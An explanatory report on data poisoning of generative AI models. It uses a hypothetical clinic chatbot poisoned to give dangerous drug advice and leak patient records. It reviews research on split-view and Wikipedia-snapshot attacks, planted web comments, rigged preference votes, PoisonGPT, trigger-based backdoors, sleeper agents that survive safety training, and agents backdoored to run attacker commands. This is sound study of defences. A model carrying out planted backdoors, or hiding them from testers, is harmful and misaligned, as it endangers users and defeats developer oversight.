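# Data poisoning of generative AI models: how corrupted training data causes false outputs and privacy leaks

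## What is data poisoning, and what harm can it do?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to make the model misbehave. An attacker adds records to the data or alters existing ones, and the developer trains the model without knowing about the changes. Poisoning a generative model, which produces text, images or code, can cause it to give false or biased answers, produce output too garbled to use, or disclose personal data that someone else contributed.

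A hypothetical clinic licenses a general-purpose language model, trains it further on its own leaflets and on past messages between staff and patients, and puts it on its website as a chatbot. An attacker wants the chatbot to tell patients on a certain blood thinner that they can safely take ibuprofen, when in fact the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. Later, the attacker wants to obtain one particular patient's record.

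### How a model learns, and from whom

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of training text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually followed more probable. It does this by minimising the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. This value is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 and about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5.

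This formula does not account for whether a passage is true. Suppose 100 training passages contain the same sentence about the blood thinner and ibuprofen, of which 70 end in "unsafe" and 30 in "safe". The average loss on those passages is lowest when the model gives "safe" a probability of 30%. Real models generalise across passages with different wording, so their probabilities don't match the proportions this exactly. Even so, the influence of a false passage depends mainly on how many other passages cover the same subject, so poisoning can have more effect on an obscure subject, which may have few.

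Developers train generative models in stages, and different people supply the data at each stage. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT as their example. That pipeline starts with pretraining, the first and largest stage, on raw internet text that is plentiful but low in quality. They cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Developers can't commission that much writing, so they scrape it from the internet.

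*Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026) lists the usual sources of training data: open collections such as Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), the developers' own scraping, data brokers, licensed material such as the Reddit posts that Google pays for, and the users of large platforms. Developers are reluctant to disclose the mix. For the clinic, the sources at this stage include anyone who has put up a web page about blood thinners.

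A pretrained model can continue text, but it needs post-training to become a dependable assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a much smaller set of good answers written by people, still by predicting the next token. In preference training, which follows, people compare alternative answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Paid annotators and, increasingly, customers supply the data for post-training. King and Saade report from their earlier study that six major US developers all use customers' chats for retraining by default.

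The clinic then fine-tunes the model again on its own files. Although the clinic formally supplies this data, patients wrote half of the messages in it, so anyone who registers as a patient and writes to the clinic contributes training data.

### What counts as data poisoning

The word "poisoning" is now used for much more than training data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that the term is insufficient on its own because it may refer to poisoned pretraining data, alignment data, a library of documents that a chatbot consults, or the chatbot's stored memory of past conversations. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning more narrowly, as an adversary controlling part of the training data. Several related problems can look like data poisoning to an outside observer.

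The attack most similar to data poisoning is model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the weights or the training procedure. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by who trains the model. In data poisoning, the victim uses their own procedure to train the model on data the attacker has corrupted, whereas in model poisoning, the attacker trains the model, possibly on corrupted data as well, and then hands it over. If the clinic had downloaded a free model that someone had already rigged, it would be a victim of model poisoning, even if its own files were clean.

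Prompt injection happens while the model is answering, not during training. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email that the clinic's chatbot has to summarise. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

People most often confuse data poisoning with retrieval manipulation. Many chatbots search the web or a database before answering and copy what they find into the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker who plants a page for the search to find can change the answer without changing the model. The page doesn't need to contain instructions, since a plausible false statement about ibuprofen, for example, is enough. Some researchers add to the confusion by calling this "RAG poisoning", but the two problems need different repairs. If the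 chatbot's operator blocks the planted page, the next answer no longer draws on it. If the falsehood is in the model's weights, removing the source doesn't correct it, and somebody has to retrain or otherwise repair the model. The same page can mislead a chatbot through search today and enter a training set next year, so nobody can tell from a false answer alone which of the two has happened.

False outputs can also come from plain mistakes. The clinic's files might include an outdated leaflet, or the model might hallucinate, meaning it produces a confident statement with no basis. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, treat hallucination as mainly a reliability problem, since no attacker is involved, and count noisy or biased training data among its causes. A model learns from accidental and planted errors in the same way, and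 a patient who follows the resulting advice bleeds in either case. Intent still matters for defence, because an attacker can study the filters and write text that evades them.

### Sorting the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can control the training data, control the model, control the outside resources the model reads when it answers, or send the model queries. Poisoning the data requires only the first kind of access, which very different people can have, such as a stranger with a website, an annotator who rates answers, or an employee who can edit the clinic's files. Some attacks also require the ability to send queries. An attacker who wants the patient's record must corrupt the data and then question the chatbot, while one who wants to spread bad advice about ibuprofen only has to corrupt the data, since real patients will ask the question.

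Attacks also differ in their goals. The NIST taxonomy uses the traditional computer security categories of integrity violations (here, false output), availability violations (output too degraded to be useful) and privacy violations (disclosure of private information). For generative models, it adds a fourth category, misuse, in which the attacker aims to remove a model's safeguards.

The remaining distinction is whether the attack needs a cue. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. The trigger can be a rare word, a whole sentence, or something as diffuse as a writing style. Untriggered poisoning changes ordinary answers with no cue in the prompt. Fendley and colleagues fit both into one scheme by describing a trigger as a function that modifies the input; in the untriggered case the function leaves the input as it was. At the clinic,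 the possibilities look like this:

| Goal | Untriggered | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| False output | The chatbot calls ibuprofen safe whenever a patient on the blood thinner asks | It does so only when the question names one brand of ibuprofen |
| Degraded output | Its answers about the drug become vague and contradictory | It produces gibberish when a set phrase appears |
| Disclosure | Ordinary questions become more likely to bring out patients' details | A phrase that only the attacker knows brings out a record |

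Each design has a drawback for the attacker. Untriggered poison affects the answers given to every patient who asks, but also those given to staff who test the chatbot before launch. A backdoor can pass those tests because the model behaves normally without the trigger, but someone must then supply the trigger for the attack to work.

### Who gets hurt

Accuracy harm is damage from false, biased or degraded output, including false statements about people. Privacy harm is damage from the disclosure or inference of personal or confidential data.

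Inaccurate outputs most obviously harm users, such as the patient who takes the ibuprofen. They can also harm the people they describe. The attacker could as easily have poisoned the chatbot to output the false claim that one of the clinic's doctors had lost her licence. She may never have opened the chatbot, and she has no simple way to find out what other users read about her in its answers.

Privacy harm falls mainly on the people whose data went into training. Models can memorise particular training records and reproduce them. In an extraction attack, an attacker recovers these records by querying the model. King and Saade note that models are more likely to memorise uncommon data and data used late in training. The clinic's files are both, since medical messages are full of unusual detail and fine-tuning is the last stage of training.

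A model can also disclose private information without reproducing a record verbatim. In membership inference, an attacker works out only whether a given record was in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a medical study of people with a rare disease, where knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. At the clinic, membership inference would show that a named person is a patient.

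Models leak training data even without poisoning, but poisoning can make the leaks worse. King and Saade cite research in which corrupting even a small fraction of a training set made both inference and extraction attacks more effective. The attacker adds corrupted records to make the model more likely to reveal other people's data.

The two harms can also occur together, when a leak exposes one person's details and falsely attributes them to another. Vassilev and colleagues observe that models that reveal email addresses and similar details sometimes assign them to the wrong person.

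### From spam filters to the open web

Data poisoning is older than generative AI. In March 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd's *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* described an attack on spam filters that learn from a user's own mail. The researchers added 100 common English words to the body of every spam message in both the training and test data, so the filter learned to treat everyday vocabulary as a sign of spam. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 85% to 67% in one version of the filter and from 94% to 84% in another. The filter still caught all the spam, but it marked more legitimate mail as spam. This was a laboratory experiment, and the researchers thought a real attack would need the cooperation of all the most active spammers.

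Their experiment predates the 2006 worm-detection attack that Vassilev and colleagues list as the first known case of poisoning. The experiment is also easy to confuse with John Graham-Cumming's 2004 MIT talk about finding words that would get spam past a filter. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the early experiments and judged poisoning to be real, but either impractical or defeatable.

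Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. Backdoors followed in 2017, when Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted one in a face-recognition system. Different people wearing a particular pair of reading glasses could then pass as a person the attacker had chosen. The attacker knew nothing about the model or the rest of its training data.

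Even so, that attacker had to get samples into a company's private dataset, which Chen and colleagues imagined an insider or an intruder doing. Training on the open web removed that obstacle, because anyone can publish text where a model developer's scraper may collect it. One pretrained model may then underlie thousands of applications, including the clinic's.

### Two numbers

Most experiments on poisoning report a poison rate and an attack success rate. The poison rate is the poisoned share of all training data. Chen and colleagues used about 50 poisoned samples against roughly 600,000 clean ones:

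50 ÷ 600,050 ≈ 0.008%, or about one sample in 12,000.

A poisoning rate should always specify whether it measures examples or tokens. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on 20,000 examples, of which 40, or 0.2%, are poisoned. If the poisoned examples average 100 tokens and the others average 400, the poisoned ones make up only 0.05% of tokens. A rate can also mislead because it shrinks as the dataset grows, even when the attacker's work stays the same. In one 2025 experiment, 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested.

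The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. It can be measured exactly for a classifier. Chen and colleagues define it as the probability that the model gives an input carrying the trigger the label that the attacker chose, and they achieved more than 90% with their 50 samples. For a chatbot, testers must first decide which answers count as successes. "Usually fine, but ask your doctor" might or might not be a success for the clinic's attacker. Suppose the testers then ask the chatbot 200 questions containing the trigger and get the dangerous advice 184 times, an attack success rate of 184 ÷ 200 = 92%. They should then put the same questions to a copy trained without the 40 poisoned examples. If that copy gives the dangerous advice 6 times, or 3%, the poison accounts for about 89 of the 92 percentage points, and the rest is ordinary error.

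## How does poisoned material get into a model's training?

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers put the poison in the training set themselves. An outside attacker has to get it past someone else's scraper, filters or staff. The clinic's attacker could try to do this through web pages and comments that a developer scrapes for pretraining, conversations and ratings used in post-training, or a ready-made dataset or model that the clinic downloads.

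### Expired domains

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found two ways for someone with little money and no inside knowledge to place bad data in a large training set.

The first is possible because many image datasets contain no images. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion web addresses, each with a caption. Its maintainers leave out the images because they would fill several hundred terabytes and because republishing other people's images raises copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from the original websites.

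Some of those websites no longer exist because their owners stopped paying for the domain names, which then went back on sale. Whoever buys one can choose which picture every later downloader receives. The caption in the list stays the same, so a model trained on the new download learns to connect that caption with the attacker's picture. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address.

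At 2023 prices, $60 a year could buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-5B. That is about 40,000 of its 408 million images. To test whether such a small share could affect a model, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of the dataset, choosing ones whose domains would have cost no more than $1,000 in total. They then trained a model that matches images to captions, and it misclassified the targeted image in 60% of trials. In a second experiment, they made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a chosen image as explicit more than 90% of the time. Both tests used models that classify images, so they don't show directly what a poisoned generator would draw.

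An attack on an old list works only if people still download the pictures. To check this, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Fewer people downloaded the older datasets, though these had more lapsed domains. Even when the dataset COYO-700M first came out in August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it.

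### Wikipedia snapshots

The second attack doesn't require the attacker to buy anything. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to scrape its live site, so developers train on the complete copies, or snapshots, that it publishes. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment would rarely end up in a snapshot.

Wikipedia starts copying its English articles into a new snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through them in numerical order at a steady pace. An attacker can use the previous snapshot to predict, usually to within about half an hour, when a particular article will be copied. An edit made shortly before then stays in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer soon corrects the live article. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

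An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, while one who edits too early gives volunteers time to remove the change. Using 18 months of editing records, the researchers estimated that well-timed edits to English Wikipedia would reach the snapshot 6.5% of the time, which they describe as being able to poison 6.5% of its articles. Across the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

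The researchers made no edits themselves, and they don't expect anyone to reach these percentages, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses. Their estimates also assume the best timing, which they chose with hindsight. But the clinic's attacker would need to poison only one article about the blood thinner, not 6.5% of Wikipedia, and could try again at the next snapshot if the first attempt failed.

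### Do these weaknesses remain?

Developers have partly closed the domain route. After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download tool to discard any image whose hash doesn't match. The option protects only those who turn it on, and three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes.

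Checking hashes also makes a developer discard a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would throw away the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless, since websites routinely resize and re-encode pictures.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia's articles be copied in random order, or that each snapshot be held back while trusted editors correct it. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini's team doesn't report that Wikipedia adopted either change. Developers now depend less on Wikipedia. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, but makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset for pretraining.

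### Comments on other people's pages

Most of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, whose pages belong to millions of different owners. An attacker can't buy or edit most of them, but can leave comments on some. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They multiplied the chances of getting through three stages:

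P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134, or about 0.13%

For the first stage, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for the software that runs comment sections, and found it on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took saved copies of pages with comments and replaced the real comments with short questions and answers. They then ran these copies through the program that Dolma 3's makers use to reduce web pages to plain text. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments and discarded the rest along with menus and other clutter.

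In the third stage, simple rules on matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a program that scores writing quality let through 47.1% of the rest. Together, these filters let through about 5.5% of the pages (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055).

These filters evaluate whole pages, so a short comment has little effect on whether a page passes. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments. When the researchers had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds to get past the filters, the survival rate didn't improve significantly.

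To get *n* poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker has to try *n* ÷ *p* pages, where *p* is the chance of inclusion. Graf and colleagues take *n* = 250 from the experiment by Anthropic and its partners in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor:

250 ÷ 0.00134 ≈ 186,000 pages

Software can automatically skip the about 96.6% of those pages that have no comment section, so the attacker would have to post only about 6,300 comments.

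### How far to trust the estimate

The number of pages could be much too low, partly because the 3.4% includes pages where only registered users can comment. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. If the attacker can use only those pages, the chance of inclusion, calculated from the published figures, falls to about 0.03%.

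The planted comments were also much shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment. They averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, 250 comments won't be enough. Matching the experiment's 420,000 tokens would take 8,400 comments.

| Assumption | Inclusions needed | Chance per page tried | Pages to try | Comments posted |
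|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 250 | 0.13% | 186,000 | 6,300 |
| Only pages that need no account | 250 | 0.03% | 820,000 | 6,300 |
| Same number of tokens as the experiment | 8,400 | 0.13% | 6.2 million | 212,000 |
| Both changes | 8,400 | 0.03% | 28 million | 212,000 |

An organised spammer could carry out even the campaign in the last row, but it is much larger than the one in the first. The experiment also tested a different behaviour, producing gibberish in response to a trigger, so its threshold may not apply to a comment that makes a false claim about a drug.

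Other uncertainties are harder to quantify. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on WordPress sites they had set up themselves, because posting on real websites could have harmed those sites' users. Their estimate therefore doesn't account for the many comments that spam filters and moderators would remove. It also doesn't account for the chance that the crawler never returns to a page after the comment goes up, because they sampled pages that Common Crawl had already collected.

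The estimate is based on one public set of filters, and a commercial developer's may be stricter or looser. An attacker might also do better than the estimate by choosing pages that are likely to pass the filters. Openness about training data has a drawback here, because this is easier when developers publish their sources and filters. The evidence makes comments a plausible route into pretraining, but 186,000 pages is a rough guide to the scale of an attack on one pipeline, not an estimate of what it would take to poison a commercial model.

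Graf and colleagues found that advertisements don't work as a route for poisoned material, even though an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of websites without asking their owners. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, without running the page's scripts, and automated advertising networks fill their slots only when a script runs. Of more than a million advertising slots in the saved pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

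The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that did run the scripts. Most of the advertisements now appeared, but generally in separate frames that the browser isolates from the rest of the page, so their text still didn't reach the scraper. About 5.6% of the slots put text on the page itself, but that text was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code. The study didn't cover sponsored articles, which publishers approve and place themselves.

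### Conversations, ratings and hired writers

Attackers can reach post-training more directly, because developers ask people to contribute to it. King and Saade found that six large US companies retrain on customers' chats by default, so anyone with an account can submit text. That text may never enter training, because the developer may use only a small selection of chats. Graf and colleagues could test a set of filters because it was public, but outsiders can't test how a developer selects chats.

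Users can poison training data by writing false statements into a conversation, or by leading the chatbot into giving a false answer and then rating it highly. These ratings can train the reward model. A standard reward model gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). For a single pair of answers, the training loss is lowest when *r*A − *r*B equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B.

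Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, and 20 of them concern the blood thinner and ibuprofen. Raters preferred the answer that warns the patient in 18 of these and the reassuring answer in 2, so the warning scores higher by ln(18 ÷ 2) ≈ 2.2. An attacker with several accounts then adds 30 votes for the reassuring answer, which now leads by 32 to 18 and scores higher by ln(32 ÷ 18) ≈ 0.6. The attacker supplied only 0.03% of all comparisons, but 60% of those on this question.

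Reinforcement learning can then amplify this effect. Next-token training roughly reproduces the proportions in its data, but reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher, so a narrow lead in the votes can lead the model to give that answer consistently. Real reward models also learn from ratings on similar questions, so honest votes about other dangerous drug combinations would partly correct the score.

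Contractors who write or rate answers have more direct access to the training data than customers do, and what they write doesn't have to be picked up by a web crawl. They also run a greater risk of being caught, because the developer knows who they are and can compare their work with that of others doing the same task. The clinic's equivalent is an employee who can edit the fine-tuning files.

Poisoned material can also come from agents, which are models that carry out tasks on websites and in software. Developers often record one agent doing a task and train a second on the recording. If the first agent follows instructions planted on a web page, an attack called prompt injection, the recording poisons the second agent's training data by presenting the action the attacker wanted as an example of good work.

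An attacker may also contribute conversations for a different purpose, to make the trained model more likely to reveal what other people wrote.

### Downloaded datasets and models

Most organisations download an existing model instead of training one from scratch, often with a ready-made dataset for fine-tuning it, and trust whoever published them. This exposes them to data poisoning if the dataset has been corrupted, and to model poisoning if the model itself has been tampered with.

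Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report from November 2026, that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's computer. The report is about coding agents, which can run programs as well as write them. A coding agent may carry out a harmful action itself, whereas a false statement from the clinic's chatbot does no harm until a patient acts on it.

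Scanning a downloaded file for malware doesn't detect a backdoor the model has learned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates malicious code hidden in a model's files from malicious behaviour the model has learned. Hidden code is a familiar problem for security software, but a learned backdoor consists only of weights, which look like any others until the trigger appears.

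Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) likewise describes two ways to introduce a backdoor, through the training data or through a malicious retrained copy of a model posted online. The company, which sells tools for checking code, found no public evidence as of July 2026 that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

That same month, Katie Paxton-Fear showed how cheaply someone could make such a copy. She is a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). She poisoned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, in about an hour and for less than $100, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026)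 adds that she needed just ten malicious training examples to make the model execute remote code, but that detail deserves some caution because it comes from an AI-written digest of news coverage.

The price covers only making the poisoned model, and an attacker would still have to persuade people to install it. Paxton-Fear also controlled the training. Anyone who downloaded her model would be a victim of model poisoning, even though she made it with poisoned examples. An attacker who slipped the same ten examples into the clinic's fine-tuning files would be poisoning data. That attacker would have less control over the result, because the clinic would mix the examples with 20,000 others and choose its own training settings.

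In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J, an open language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The demonstration used no poisoned examples. The editing method calculates a small change to the weights in one layer, which replaces a single fact and leaves most other answers unchanged. The company then uploaded the model to a public hub under a name one letter away from the original developer's. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* notes that the model "looked just like the real one".

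PoisonGPT was therefore a case of model poisoning, although poisoned data can cause the same kind of falsehood. Even a full audit of GPT-J's training data would have found nothing wrong, but comparing the downloaded file with the original developer's published version would have exposed the change.

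## How much poison is enough, and does it survive later training?

Poison in a training set may have no effect, either because there is too little of it to change the model's behaviour or because later training undoes the change. For example, if a false web page about ibuprofen enters pretraining, its effect must survive the developer's post-training and then the clinic's own fine-tuning to reach a patient.

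### Four attacks at 0.1%

Pretraining is expensive, so early studies of poisoning in large language models mostly focused on fine-tuning. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) was the first study to poison such models during pretraining and test whether the effects lasted through post-training.

The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million (0.1%) came from poisoned documents. Each poisoned document was an invented conversation between a user and an assistant. The models then went through clean post-training, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.

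The researchers tried four goals, each with its own set of models:

| Goal | Trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish when the trigger was present |
| Repeat the contents of the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Models above 1 billion weights leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
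| Prefer one product to its rival, or get a factual comparison wrong | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

The third attack failed, but traces of it survived post-training. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, which clean models didn't do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the data in a full run, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer.

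The researchers measured the fourth attack's success by giving each model two ready-made answers, one for each side of a comparison, and checking which one the model assigned a higher probability. A shift on this test shows that the poison changed the model's preferences, but it doesn't show how often a user would see the false answer.

In a further round of training, the researchers used less poison for the gibberish attack. The attack still worked clearly at 0.001% of tokens, or 1 million tokens, but not at 0.0001%.

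These experiments couldn't show whether the share or the amount of poison mattered, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. If a backdoor needs 0.1% of all tokens, an attacker would have to supply 10 billion tokens to poison a model trained on 10 trillion. If it needs a fixed amount, the attacker must supply about the same number of tokens however large the training set is.

### 250 documents

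Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, set out to separate the two. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained 72 models from scratch. They used four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights) and gave each model about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which makes eight combinations of model and dataset. Each combination received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the researchers repeated every run with three random seeds:

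8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models

The poison was again meant to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

The researchers compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −log *p* over the tokens of a text, where *p* is each token's probability. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable. A perplexity of 100 means a typical token had a probability of about 1%.

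With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work at any size. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens in all, which is a very different share of the smallest and largest training sets:

Smallest model: 420,000 ÷ (600 million × 20) = 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%

Largest model: 420,000 ÷ (13 billion × 20) = 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

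The largest model therefore learned the backdoor about as well as the smallest, although it saw the same poison among nearly 22 times as much data. The result also fits the earlier one, since the threshold lies between 168,000 and 420,000 poisoned tokens for Souly's team and between 100,000 and 1 million for Zhang's.

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set gives an attacker more places to insert the same number of documents. That conclusion applies most directly to the kind of backdoor they tested. They didn't plant false beliefs or test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

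Planting a false belief could well work differently from planting a rare trigger. The trigger appears nowhere in the clean data, so every passage containing it is poisoned, however large the training set. But accurate pages about a drug interaction, for example, become more numerous as the training set grows. If there are 250 false pages and 1,000 accurate ones, the false pages make up 20% of the training material on the subject. In a training set ten times as large, with 10,000 accurate pages, they make up 2.4%. These percentages are only a rough guide to what a model learns, but they are a good reason not to apply the figure of 250 to falsehoods that have no trigger.

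### The number needed in fine-tuning

An attacker with access to fine-tuning data needs fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate. They fitted a curve to the results, where *k* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the size of the dataset:

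Attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

According to this curve, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to reach an 80% success rate, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The clinic's attacker, with 40 poisoned examples among 20,000, would reach about 84%. The researchers warn that other curves would fit their data equally well, and a backdoor that gives bad drug advice may be easier or harder to learn than one that switches off refusals.

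They found much the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, had a much larger effect than dataset size. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The clinic's attacker doesn't set that rate, so they can't know in advance how many examples will be enough.

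The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning experiments with a backdoor that makes an agent secretly take an extra action. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share of the training data didn't, but fewer than 750 never produced a working backdoor.

### When clean training follows

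Souly and colleagues also studied how backdoors fade. They planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, by resuming its pretraining from a saved checkpoint. They then continued with at least 1,700 steps of clean training. The backdoor's success rate was close to 100% in every case when clean training began. The backdoor then weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had spread the poison through the earlier training. They couldn't explain the differences. In the Llama experiments, clean fine-tuning after the poisoned examples eventually brought the success rate close to zero.

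The paper's appendix describes a small imitation of safety training. An unwanted switch to German stood in for harmful behaviour, so the "safe" examples were German questions with English answers. Training on 2,000 of these examples almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. In the poisoned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%.

This test was easy for the defender because the examples showed the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose examples so precisely.

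In other research, backdoors planted after pretraining sometimes survived later training and sometimes did not. Souly and colleagues recount that Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), fine-tuned a version of Anthropic's Claude to have two kinds of backdoor, and that both survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that was planted through examples of refusals during supervised fine-tuning and then deactivated by direct preference optimization (DPO) on clean data.

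### A backdoor that survives the whole process

The strongest evidence that poison can pass from pretraining into a finished product comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers used Qwen3, an open design from Alibaba, to train models from scratch with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned.

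The researchers then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, first with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The poison linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a program the attacker chooses.

They tested two triggers. The first was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The second was any file path containing a particular company's name. An employee of that company might type such a path in a normal request, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything after the model's release. Paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents worked as well as those that did.

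The headline results count a test request as a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. By that measure, the ordinary-text trigger succeeded on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of requests, from the smallest model to the largest. The success rates for a single attempt, given in the paper's appendix, are much lower:

| Model size | At least one hit in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
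|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |

Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets. The wide ranges for the two smaller models show that chance differences between runs have a large effect on whether a model learns a backdoor.

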